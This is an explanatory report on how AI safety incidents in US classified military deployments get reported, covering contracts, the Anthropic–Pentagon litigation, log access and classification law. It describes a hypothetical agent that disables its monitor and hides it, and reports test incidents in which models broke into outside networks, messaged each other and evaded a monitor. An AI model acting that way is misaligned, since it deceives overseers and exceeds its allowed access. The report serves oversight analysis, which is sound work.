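# Reporting AI safety incidents that occur in classified deployments

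## What is a classified AI deployment, and what counts as a safety incident in one?

A classified AI deployment is the use of an AI model on a government network approved for Secret, Top Secret or more restricted information. Most of these models are large language models, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which commercial companies train for the public and then adapt for soldiers and intelligence analysts. In the United States, such deployments went from rare to routine in about two years. Over the same period, legislators and the companies wrote rules for reporting serious failures of AI models. They had mostly public products in mind, so they could largely ignore a problem that arises on classified networks, where people who witness a failure may break the law if they describe it to the wrong person, and the company that built the model may have no way of knowing it happened.

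Classified information is information that a government has formally marked for protection because its release could damage national security. Executive Order 13526, signed by President Obama in 2009, sets three levels according to the harm a leak could do: Confidential ("damage"), Secret ("serious damage") and Top Secret ("exceptionally grave damage"). Within these levels, compartments restrict information about a particular source, method or programme to people on a separate access list. A clearance is the government's decision that a person or company is eligible to receive classified information up to a given level. Under the need-to-know rule, a cleared person may still see a piece of classified information only if their official duties require it. A safety researcher at an AI company who holds a Top Secret clearance therefore has no general right to read classified details about a failure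 of the company's own model.

The Pentagon grades commercial cloud services on a separate scale of "impact levels". Level 2 is for public and other low-risk data, Levels 4 and 5 are for sensitive but unclassified information, and Level 6 is for information classified up to Secret. Top Secret systems fall outside the scale and follow other rules. The line between Levels 5 and 6 matters because the Pentagon uses commercial models on both sides of it. GenAI.mil, the chatbot platform it offers to millions of service members, civilian staff and contractors, is unclassified, so a failure there is not a classified incident, even if the same company also supplies models for classified systems.

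### Who controls what

A deployment usually involves four parties. The frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, supplies the model. A cloud host, such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft, runs the servers. An integrator, a type of contractor, builds the developer's model into a government system. The best-known integrator is Palantir, whose Maven Smart System helps the military analyse intelligence data. The government operator, such as a targeting cell or an intelligence office, types the prompts, reads the answers and acts on them.

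Much of what the public knows about the division of control comes from a lawsuit. In early 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, declared Claude's developer, Anthropic, a "supply chain risk". Congress created that label for suppliers that an adversary could use to sabotage a military system. Anthropic sued, and the lawsuit produced evidence about what a developer can do to a model after handing it over.

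Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Once Anthropic provides a model to the Department or a prime contractor, it cannot access, alter or shut down the model, and it cannot see the prompts. The model does not change on its own, and updating it means training a new model to replace it. The cloud providers and the Department test each new model before it goes live, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises the tests. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has a monitor that records a risk score for prompts, but the monitor cannot intervene and Anthropic cannot read the scores. There may therefore be a record of a possible problem that the people who know the model best cannot read.

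These findings are firmer than most on this subject because the government initially argued the opposite. On 17 March 2026, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in a declaration that it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, did not repeat the claim. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the Department's "true concern".

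OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), a blog post published the day after the company reached its deal, describes a quite different division of control. It says OpenAI's models run only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as a drone's own computer. The company keeps control of what it calls its safety stack, the classifiers and other safeguards around the model, and can update it. Cleared OpenAI engineers work alongside government staff, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop". OpenAI expects these arrangements to let it verify for itself that nobody crosses its red lines.

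That is the seller's account, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed". The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* supports part of that account, based on more than 400 pages of contract papers that the outlet obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. An amendment dated 27 February 2026 provides for embedded OpenAI engineers, who can go as far forward as the combatant commands, but the government blacked out the section on oversight. Two other documents contained a request from the Department that OpenAI minimise its models' refusals. OpenAI and the Department both told the outlet that these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract has no such term.

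If both accounts are accurate, a cleared OpenAI researcher could see a failure on one system while Anthropic could not see the same failure on another, so generalisations about what "the developer" knows need care.

### The Pentagon's agreements, 2025–2026

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Defense Department began using Claude Gov through partners' platforms in March 2025. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed prototype contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Intercept found that the four companies agreed to build tools for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting" and to brief the military on the risks of future models.

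The dispute began that autumn over GenAI.mil, when the Department wanted Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Department contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that in mid-February the Department was pressing all four developers and Anthropic was holding out. Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. That afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, giving those that depended on it six months to do so, and Hegseth announced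 the supply-chain designation. The formal letter followed in early March.

OpenAI reached its agreement for classified networks the same day, 27 February, and added further wording on surveillance on 2 March. The added terms also bar the Department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), from using OpenAI's services without a new agreement. Google and xAI soon made classified deals too. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) lists the eight companies whose agreements the Department announced in May: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Anthropic is not on the list. The eight companies are to put their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use", though Oracle and Amazon are included at least as much for their servers as for any model, and Nvidia is best known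 for chips.

Replacing Claude has taken the Pentagon months. In mid-March, while the military was using Anthropic's products in its operations in Iran, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said that even starting the transition would take more than a month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that by 10 September Michael put the move at about 90% complete, with the Maven work finished "months ago" and newer ChatGPT and Grok models in Claude's place. Michael also conceded that relying on a single model had been a mistake.

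On 5 October the BBC's Spanish-language service reported that the Department had stopped using Anthropic's tools, in a story Prensa Libre ran as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, then said the same on CBS and added that the switch had not disrupted operations. Sankar and Michael both have a stake in the handover looking smooth, but nothing contradicts their claim that the Department stopped using Anthropic's tools. It is unclear whether this includes Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. Press reports in April said the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was beginning to deploy it.

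The litigation is unresolved. Two courts heard the case because the Department had used two statutes against Anthropic. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the designation under the first statute was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned for the majority that the Department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design so that it would not perform national-security tasks (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). This fear seems to be about what Anthropic might build into a model before delivery, which is compatible with Lin's finding that the company has no control afterwards.

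On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. A win would not by itself put Claude back on classified networks, because Lin's ruling also leaves the Department free to choose its suppliers.

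### Four kinds of incident

The term "safety incident" covers events that have little in common except that an AI model was involved. Four kinds are worth separating: misbehaviour by the model, errors that cause harm, misuse by authorised users, and security compromises.

Misbehaviour means that the model acts against the intentions of the people who built or run it. The risk grows when a model works as an agent, carrying out multi-step tasks with little supervision. This has already happened. According to The Intercept, OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that semi-autonomous models broke into other companies' networks during testing. Misbehaviour that does no visible damage can still be the most important thing to know about a model, because the same model may be running in many other places.

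An error occurs when a model attempts the task it was given and gets it wrong. The damage may be obvious while the cause remains unclear, because many people handle a mistaken output before anyone fires. An American airstrike on the first day of the Iran war killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. The Wall Street Journal had reported that US Central Command used Claude in the bombardment, including for "target identification". When Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in that strike, he said he did not know. These accounts don't establish that a model picked the target, or that it picked wrongly, but they show that a developer can be unable to say whether its model was involved in an event.

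The most familiar kind of safety incident is a security compromise, which includes theft, sabotage and unauthorised access. The main target is the model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves, because anyone who copies them has the model. Sabotage can also come from the supplier's side, which the government said it feared in Anthropic's case.

Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill in October 2026 that would require large AI contractors to report several of these things to the Pentagon. The examples Vincent gives from the bill include stolen model weights, sabotage, evaded safeguards and "unprompted autonomous actions", but not misuse by the government's own staff.

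Misuse is the hardest type of incident to define. With a public product, it means a customer breaking the company's rules. On a classified network, the customer is the government, which interprets the laws that bind it and, since Hegseth's January order, has also insisted on its own terms of use. Under an "any lawful use" clause with no exceptions, only illegal use counts as misuse, and the Department's own lawyers will usually be the first to decide what is legal.

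There is a serious case for leaving it there. Elected leaders, not vendors, answer for military decisions. Michael said that Anthropic had suggested in a December 2025 meeting that the Department phone the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. A commander would understandably object to that. Amodei has publicly agreed that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

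Anthropic replied that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote existing statutes, and that a lawful use can therefore still be an abuse. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology took up this argument in court, pointing to the breadth of the data that the Department and other agencies already collect (ACLU and CDT, 2026). OpenAI's contract offers their argument some support, because three days after the deal OpenAI and the Department added that the ban on domestic surveillance extends to personal data the government buys on the open market.

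Even explicit limits leave room for dispute. OpenAI's published wording bars "intentional" surveillance of Americans and "deliberate" tracking, so an analyst who collected Americans' data while pursuing a foreign target could deny breaking the rule. The weapons clause applies only where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control, and the Department writes its own policy. OpenAI responds that the contract holds the Department to the laws and policies as they stand today. The published excerpt cites the 2023 directive on autonomous weapons by date, but in a sentence about testing rather than human control.

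A developer that raises such a question also takes a risk. In the memo that justified Anthropic's designation, Michael complained that the company's leaders had questioned the use of their technology during active operations. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the complaint stemmed from a comment that one unnamed executive made to a software vendor. Amodei had already told the Department that Anthropic did not object to the use.

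### Four hypothetical events

The following invented events, one for each kind of incident, are test cases for the reporting rules. The misuse case is deliberately clear-cut, so that the dispute over lawful use does not distract from the question of who must be told.

- Event A, concealed misbehaviour: an AI agent working on a Secret network disables the software that monitors it and hides this from its operators. Nobody is hurt.
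- Event B, fatal error: a model wrongly nominates a target. Officers review the nomination and approve it, and the strike kills 60 civilians.
- Event C, forbidden use: an official with authorised access uses a model for domestic surveillance that both the law and the contract forbid. The model itself works as designed.
- Event D, stolen weights: someone steals a model's weights from a classified server. The thief can now run the model anywhere, outside any contract or usage policy.

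## What do developers and the public learn about events inside classified systems?

Deadlines for reporting an AI incident usually start when the developer learns of it, so an incident the developer never discovers usually has no deadline. What a developer can discover depends mostly on who holds the logs, which record what users asked a model and what the model did in response.

### Who holds the logs

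On a public service, the developer can build monitoring into the product. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes block it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. A developer with access to logs can also search them months later for something nobody was looking for at the time. Outsiders also help uncover incidents, because users complain and the victims of an attack try to trace it.

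Much of this is unavailable on an isolated network. A log that quotes a Secret prompt is also Secret, so it stays on the government's system, where only cleared people with a need to know may open it. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, and the court found that Anthropic's usage policy was "a purely contractual limit", which the company had no technical means of enforcing.

Anthropic knew in general terms what its customers were doing. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) lists intelligence analysis and modelling and simulation among the uses. That is enough information to write a usage policy, but not to find out that a specific incident occurred.

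Even if Anthropic could read the risk scores that Claude Gov's monitor records, it might miss the failures that matter most. The court describes the monitor as scoring prompts, but in Event A the prompt could be an ordinary request and the failure could lie entirely in what the agent did next. Someone would have to read a record of the agent's actions to catch that, and it is not clear that operators always keep one. *Drawing the Line* (2026), an analysis by Shanghai's Fudan University of the Pentagon's AI policy, notes that the Department's rules require traceability in general terms. It argues for more detailed standards that would specify, among other things, which tasks require a log of inputs and outputs and which contractors must cooperate with an investigation.

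A developer without logs depends on its customers to report problems. Outside the negotiations over usage limits, Anthropic "only ever received positive feedback" about Claude's performance from its government customers, according to the court. Claude may have worked very well, but the one complaint that the government's lawyers kept citing suggests that customers may have missed less obvious failures. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic found out and worked with its partners to fix the problem. People report a refusal because it stops their work. A wrong answer that looks right, or an agent that hides what it did, doesn't interrupt anyone's work and so may go unreported.

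### What the contracts provide

OpenAI's agreement, which includes company-run classifiers and cleared staff, is the best-documented attempt to let a developer see more of what happens inside classified systems. If the cleared safety researchers can read the right logs, they could plausibly notice Event A or Event C. But OpenAI's announcement omits how many researchers there are, which logs they can open and whether they may tell an uncleared colleague what they find. The contract language it quotes does not require anyone to be notified of a malfunction. OpenAI could end the contract if the government broke the terms, though the company said it did not expect that to happen.

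The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* questions how a team of experts could oversee an institution with more than two million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian staff. The task is less difficult than those numbers suggest, because only some of these people use AI on classified networks and classifiers can screen far more prompts than a person can read. The question is still fair, because experts who notice a problem may not be able to act on it. Altman told his employees that Hegseth would have the final say over how the Pentagon used the contract, according to a CNBC report that The Intercept cites.

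The blacked-out "System Oversight" section of the 27 February amendment may contain the answers. It might set out what OpenAI may monitor and whom it must tell, or it might equally describe how the government oversees OpenAI's system, with no role for the company.

None of the documents that The Intercept obtained about xAI or Google contains an oversight section, but this is weak evidence that those companies have less insight than OpenAI into events on classified systems. The xAI and Google documents concern the prototype deals that began in July 2025, not what the two companies later agreed for classified systems. OpenAI's was the only classified-network contract in the release, and The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent documents from the other companies.

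All four prototype contracts have an information-sharing provision. The companies brief the Department on how their models perform, and the Department may give them test datasets and briefings on missions and threats. Both sides could use these exchanges to report failures, but nothing that The Intercept describes requires them to. The same is true of a working group that, according to OpenAI, the Department planned to set up with AI developers and cloud providers.

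The public knows about Google's classified contract only through secondhand reports. Fudan University cites an April Reuters report, based on a story in The Information, that the deal allows "any lawful government purpose" and gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions. The contract reportedly also has wording against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human supervision. These reports don't establish what Google can see, since a company without a veto could still receive logs. They do suggest that if Google saw something it disliked but the government considered lawful, it could do little more than object.

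The disputed request for fewer refusals affects which warning signs would exist. OpenAI and the Department say the wording "minimal refusal rates" comes from a draft and is not in the contract. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* points out that the outlet had asked only for final documents and that none was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document with this wording was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. The government blacked out the corresponding text in the 27 February amendment, so outsiders cannot check whether it contains the wording.

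Anthropic advertised that its Claude Gov models "refuse less" when they handle classified information. This has a legitimate purpose, since an intelligence analyst could hardly work with a model that refused to process every document marked Secret. But a refusal is also one of the few signs of misuse that someone can notice without reading the logs, so the official in Event C would leave fewer traces with a model that almost never refuses.

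### The Venezuela raid

On 3 January 2026, US special operations forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The public heard about Claude's part in the operation almost six weeks later, from anonymous sources. The Wall Street Journal reported that forces had used Claude through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) cites two people with knowledge of the matter who said the military used Claude during the operation itself.

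Claude's role is much less clear. Small Wars Journal's *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Maduro Venezuela Raid* (2026), a summary of the Wall Street Journal's story, mentions AI-enabled targeting that helped with the bombing of several sites in Caracas, but does not establish how much of that work Claude did. Anthropic said it could not comment on any specific operation. None of these reports alleges that the model malfunctioned, so the case is evidence of use, not of a safety incident.

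A senior official told Axios that an Anthropic executive had asked an executive at Palantir whether the raid had involved Claude. The Palantir executive took the question as disapproval, according to a story in The Hill summarised by Fortune (2026). The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, told Fortune that the Department was reviewing its relationship with Anthropic.

Anthropic disputes this version and denied that the outreach was meant to signal disapproval of any operation, according to Scientific American. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reports that when Hegseth raised the matter in person on 24 February, Amodei went further, saying the company had raised no such concerns and had not even discussed the topic with Palantir beyond standard operating conversations. A routine question that one listener found hostile would fit nearly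 all of these accounts, but nobody has published the conversation.

A developer that cannot see the logs can learn about an incident only by asking, and the obvious party to ask is the integrator, which built the system. After this episode, any supplier would hesitate to ask. Pentagon officials objected to what they saw as a vendor second-guessing a military operation, and they might have welcomed a narrower question about whether the model had worked properly. But a developer can't easily ask how its model performed in an operation without first asking whether the military used it there.

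### The Iran campaign

More is public about AI in the Iran war, in part because officials were proud of it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in May that the military had used Palantir's Maven system for strikes on 13,000 targets over 38 days, according to Fudan University. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that the military relied on a platform incorporating Claude when it struck 1,000 targets on the first day. Claude therefore seems to have been part of a system that processed targets on a huge scale, but its role in any individual strike is unknown.

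This includes the strike in the southern town of Minab that killed the 120 schoolchildren. Amodei could not say what role Claude had played there, but he told Bloomberg that the use had not violated Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision. Both statements can be true, since the company's limit on weapons covers lethal autonomous warfare. If an officer approves each strike, the use complies with that limit even when the model makes a catastrophic error. Amodei appears to have been relying on the military's word that an officer approved this strike, because Anthropic has no way of checking.

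The same could happen with Event B. The developer would read about the 60 deaths in the news and believe, perhaps correctly, that nobody had broken its rules. It might never find out that its model nominated the target.

The evidence about Minab does not show that AI caused the strike. Fudan University summarises an Associated Press investigation in which experts identified a munition, probably an American Tomahawk missile, hitting a compound metres from the school. The experts thought the school might have been hit during a series of strikes on a nearby Revolutionary Guard facility. No independent organisation had been able to enter the area. Fudan University declines to blame an AI system and notes that old target data or poor verification could produce this kind of error. Either problem could occur without a language model being involved.

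To settle the question, investigators would have to know where the target came from, whether a model raised its priority and what the reviewing officers saw. Most of that information would be in classified records. In June, Amnesty International USA reported that the Pentagon had still not released its own investigation, and that the Senate Armed Services Committee had voted to restrict Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon did so. The investigation may not cover the software. Evidence may also be lost. MeriTalk reported that the president's directive required the military and its contractors to remove all Anthropic software from their networks by 29 September. The public does not know whether anyone preserved the logs.

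The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a public monitor of AI incidents, compiled from press coverage, that now includes the Minab strike. The entry, *Anthropic's Claude AI Implicated in Deadly Iranian School Attack* (2026), has an AI-generated summary and acknowledges uncertainty about exactly how the military used Claude. Counts of military AI incidents based on this database will therefore include a case in which nobody has established the AI's role.

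### The break-ins of summer 2026

The incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' networks during testing show that much more becomes public when the developer has the logs. Disclosure was also easier in these cases because they were the companies' own tests, not a customer's deployment. Even so, the companies' first accounts were incomplete.

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, was the first to report the incident publicly. It detected an AI agent in its systems and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company connected the alert to the intrusion the next day. On 21 July it notified Hugging Face and published a preliminary account. In updates a week later, OpenAI (2026) added that its models had also got into four accounts on four other services during the incident, and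 a few more in other tests. It published a full technical report on 26 August, the same day that METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, released their own investigation.

Two days from alert to publication is fast, but the date of discovery is less clear than it first appeared. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May one of the company's teams had seen agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp the significance of this. A regulator could argue that OpenAI discovered the problem in May, on 5 July or on 19 July. This all happened inside one company that owned all the records. In a classified deployment, the first person to notice something odd would probably work for a different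 organisation from the people able to interpret it.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, starting on 23 July. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes what each model did and reports that the company had reviewed 141,006 test runs. Two of the three affected organisations had not noticed the intrusions until Anthropic told them. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* notes that Anthropic had still not reached the third when it published its account.

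Anthropic then had to correct itself twice. In August, while assembling records for METR, its staff realised that the search had missed some tests with internet access. They found a fourth incident, from January. The company widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the company found no other cases as serious.

The second correction changed Anthropic's explanation of the incidents. In July, Anthropic had attributed them mainly to operational failure, because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. After closer study, it concluded that the models had reasoned with a bias towards continuing and had acted recklessly. Anthropic conceded that it "should have avoided making such strong claims" about what Claude believed.

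Its researchers changed their minds partly by rerunning the models from chosen points in the transcripts, with the evidence altered, to see whether the models would still attack. They also tested several monitors on the old transcripts. One would have missed the worst case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. The researchers could not have done this work with only a risk score or a short unclassified summary. To do the same after Event A, a developer would need either cleared researchers on an approved system or a transcript with the secrets redacted and the relevant clues intact.

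A government can share this kind of information when it wants to. On 3 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, told OpenAI that models had gone beyond the permitted scope of an evaluation that started on 25 July. Two of the 19 events it identified involved an OpenAI model. Unlike a targeting cell, the institute exists to test models and talk to developers about them.

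As part of the official response to the break-ins, the White House was working with the companies on "secret safety measures" by 5 August, according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026).

### Are leaks, lawsuits and journalism a substitute?

Much of what the public knows about Claude on classified networks came out because of a conflict between Anthropic and the Department. The reports on Venezuela appeared during a contract dispute, and the sworn evidence about Anthropic's lack of access exists because the company sued. OpenAI, Google and xAI have had no comparable dispute with the Department, and less is known about their classified work. Relying on such disputes for information is therefore a poor way to learn about accidents.

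Leakers also choose what to leak. The official who told Axios about Anthropic's question to Palantir was making a case against Anthropic. That doesn't make the story false, but an official who wanted to hide a malfunction would have had no reason to talk to a reporter.

Of the four hypothetical events, Event C probably has the best chance of reaching the press, since illegal surveillance of Americans tends to trouble the people who know about it and is easy for readers to understand. The press would report the strike in Event B, as it did the one at Minab, but not the model's role. Event D might surface if the thief sold or published the weights. Event A is technical and has no victims and few witnesses, so it would probably stay secret, even though developers could learn more from it than from the others.

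Freedom-of-information lawsuits are slow, and the law exempts properly classified records. The Intercept's suit produced contracts with the most relevant section blacked out, and such suits are unlikely to produce a targeting system's logs.

Press coverage has prompted most of the public debate about what these contracts should say, which a confidential reporting system would not have done. But a reporting system is mainly meant to get detailed evidence quickly to people who can fix the model, whether or not the public ever hears about it. With news coverage, the public hears first, and the developer may learn no more than any other reader.

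The government may already do this job well in private, with good logs and frank conversations with cleared staff at the companies. None of the leaks, court papers or contracts described here reveals a confirmed malfunction of a commercial model on a classified network, but this may be because any reports stayed inside the government. Outsiders had less to guess about in the summer cases because Anthropic published both the number of incidents it found and the number of transcripts it searched, though self-reporting has its weaknesses. No comparable figures are public for any classified deployment.

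## What do classification rules allow a developer to disclose?

A developer that learns of a failure on a classified network still has to work out whom it may tell. Besides the rules on classified information, contract terms and federal regulations restrict a lot of unclassified information about government work, so a company can get into trouble for a disclosure that contains no classified information.

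### What the government can classify

*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) defines classified information. It is still in force, and the July 2026 text of the security regulations for contractors relies on it. An official may classify information only if four conditions hold. The official must have the authority to classify. The government must own or control the information, or the information must come from work done by or for the government. The information must relate to at least one of eight subjects. The official must also expect its disclosure to damage national security and be able to describe the damage.

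The eight subjects include military operations, intelligence methods and the "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems". Most serious AI failures on a government network would fit at least one of them.

The condition about ownership and control is more useful to a developer. The prompts, outputs and logs on a military network are under government control. A commercial model a company trained at its own expense and sells to the public usually isn't, even if the government runs a copy. Nuclear weapons information is an exception, because the Energy Department can classify some of it under the Atomic Energy Act even when a private company generated it. A developer whose public model produced a workable bomb design could not assume it was free to publish the design.

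Nobody at an AI company has the authority to make an original classification decision, but staff do make "derivative" decisions, which apply one an official has already made. *§ 117.13 Classification*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, requires contractor staff who "incorporate, paraphrase, restate, or generate in new form" classified information to carry its markings over to the new document. If a cleared engineer summarises a Secret log for a colleague, the summary is normally Secret too.

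The engineer can avoid this if the log's markings or a classification guide show that the relevant facts are unclassified. A guide lists which facts about a programme are classified and at what level. A senior official must personally approve it. The contractor may suggest changes, but the agency that awarded the contract makes the final decision.

Under the order, when only a small part of a document is classified, its writers should also move that part to a classified annex "whenever practicable" and leave the rest unclassified. This is the most natural form for an incident report that people without clearances need to read, but somebody has to decide that the split is practicable and draft both parts.

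### Bad reasons to classify, and how to object

Under Obama's order, officials may not classify information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. This should help anyone who wants to report the illegal surveillance in Event C. It should also help with Event A if the agent could disable the monitor only because an administrator had set it up badly.

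The ban is weaker than it looks because it concerns only the motive for classifying. Officials who classify the log from Event A can argue that it reveals a weakness in a working system, and they may be sincere even if they are also embarrassed. In Event C, the illegality of the surveillance is no reason to classify it, but the surveillance method may be secret for a good reason, and describing the crime without describing the method may be hard. The order also directs officials not to classify information when they have significant doubt about the need, but it specifies that this rule gives nobody a right that a court could enforce.

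A company that thinks an agency has classified something improperly can challenge the decision, but must keep protecting the information in the meantime. It first asks the contracting agency for a remedy. If that fails, it submits a formal written challenge with its reasons and a proposed correction. After 60 days without a written answer, it asks for help from the agency that supervises its clearance. After 120 days without a response, it may appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. The panel's members come from the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, and the offices of the national intelligence director and the national security adviser. If the panel overrules an agency, the agency's head can appeal to the president, and the information stays classified until the president decides.

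Challenging a classification is far too slow for an incident report, since state reporting laws set deadlines in days, though it may be a reasonable way to settle the status of a technical manual. Only "authorized holders" of the information can bring a challenge, so a developer with no access to the logs, like Anthropic, has nothing to challenge.

The regulations forbid the government to punish a contractor for challenging a classification decision. Companies may not trust this protection, now that a federal court has found that the Pentagon unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it.

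Someone who challenges a classification might well be right, and Pentagon leaders have acknowledged in general terms that information is wrongly classified. In a memo of 5 October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg blamed outdated procedures for "incorrect classifications" that trap vital data, as Lawrence (2026) reported in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*. An earlier notice to industry mentioned hundreds of officials with the power to classify, high error rates and frequent over-classification. The Department made these statements while seeking to replace the old process, and it gave no figure for the error rate, so the scale of the problem is uncertain. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, agreed that over-classification was a real concern.

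Feinberg's remedy is a pilot of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI tools the Air Force developed. His memo called for a small deployment within six months. If the pilot succeeds, ACME is to become the Department's single reference for original classification decisions. The Department was rolling out a new system by 24 November, according to Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026). ACME might eventually give a developer a quick, consistent answer about whether it can disclose a model's behaviour. Wallin warned that AI could also misclassify information faster than people do, and a wrong entry in a single reference would affect everyone who relies on it.

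### What binds the company and its staff

Every cleared employee signs a nondisclosure agreement with the government, usually Standard Form 312, which continues to apply after the employee changes jobs. The employer isn't a party to it, so an AI company can't release its engineers from it, even if the company has promised to be open about incidents. Whistleblower rules don't necessarily permit disclosure either. Under *1803.907 Classified information*, a NASA contracting rule, the protections for contractors' employees create no new right to disclose classified information.

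The company's own obligations start with the contract's security specification, which in Pentagon contracts is normally DD Form 254. The eCFR's *§ 2004.30 Security classification requirements and guidance* requires the specification to identify the classified parts of the work, the guides that apply and the officials who interpret them. It must also include any authorisation to disclose information about the contract. An agency could use this to approve, before any incident, a short unclassified notice to the developer's safety team, for example. The agency can revise the specification during the contract, so it could add such approval to existing contracts too. No specification for a classified AI deployment appears to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether any agency has given such approval.

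The eCFR's *§ 117.15 Safeguarding classified information* also bars a contractor from giving the public unclassified information about a classified contract without prior review and approval, including in sales brochures and reports to stockholders. The short list of exceptions includes the contract's existence, general subject, type and, in most cases, value, as well as whether the company will hire or dismiss people because of it. The list does not include how well the product worked. The company must also request approval before it publishes declassified material.

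Many defence contracts add a broader restriction, clause 252.204-7000 of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Pentagon's purchasing rules. The Federal Acquisition Regulations System's *252.204-7000 Disclosure of information* bars the contractor from releasing unclassified information about the contract, or any related programme, to anyone outside its own organisation. The main exceptions are for information already in the public domain and for releases that the contracting officer has approved in writing. State regulators and auditors count as outsiders, but the company's own safety researchers do not, so the clause does not stop cleared engineers from giving uncleared colleagues a properly unclassified account of Event A. A developer that works as a subcontractor, as Anthropic did with Palantir, has to send requests for approval to the Pentagon through the main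 contractor.

Companies rarely seem to ask for approval. In May 2026 the Department sought to extend the clause's approval process for three more years. It expected about 415 responses a year from 280 respondents, at three hours per response, according to PRIA's *Defense Department Extends Administrative Data Collection Again* (2026), a summary by a service that tracks federal notices. These figures cover all kinds of defence work, from press releases to technical papers.

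It is unclear which AI deals contain the clause. The Code of Federal Regulations requires contracting officers to use it when a contractor will handle unclassified information that may be unsuitable for release, as work on a military AI system surely would involve. But the Pentagon announced OpenAI's 2025 prototype deal as an "other transaction agreement", a flexible type of contract to which the standard purchasing rules generally don't apply, so any restriction on releases has to be written into the agreement itself. According to *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations*, the Pentagon has also been replacing the DFARS part by part with interim texts that took effect from 1 February 2026. The wording in a new contract may therefore differ, though the May notice suggests the approval requirement has survived.

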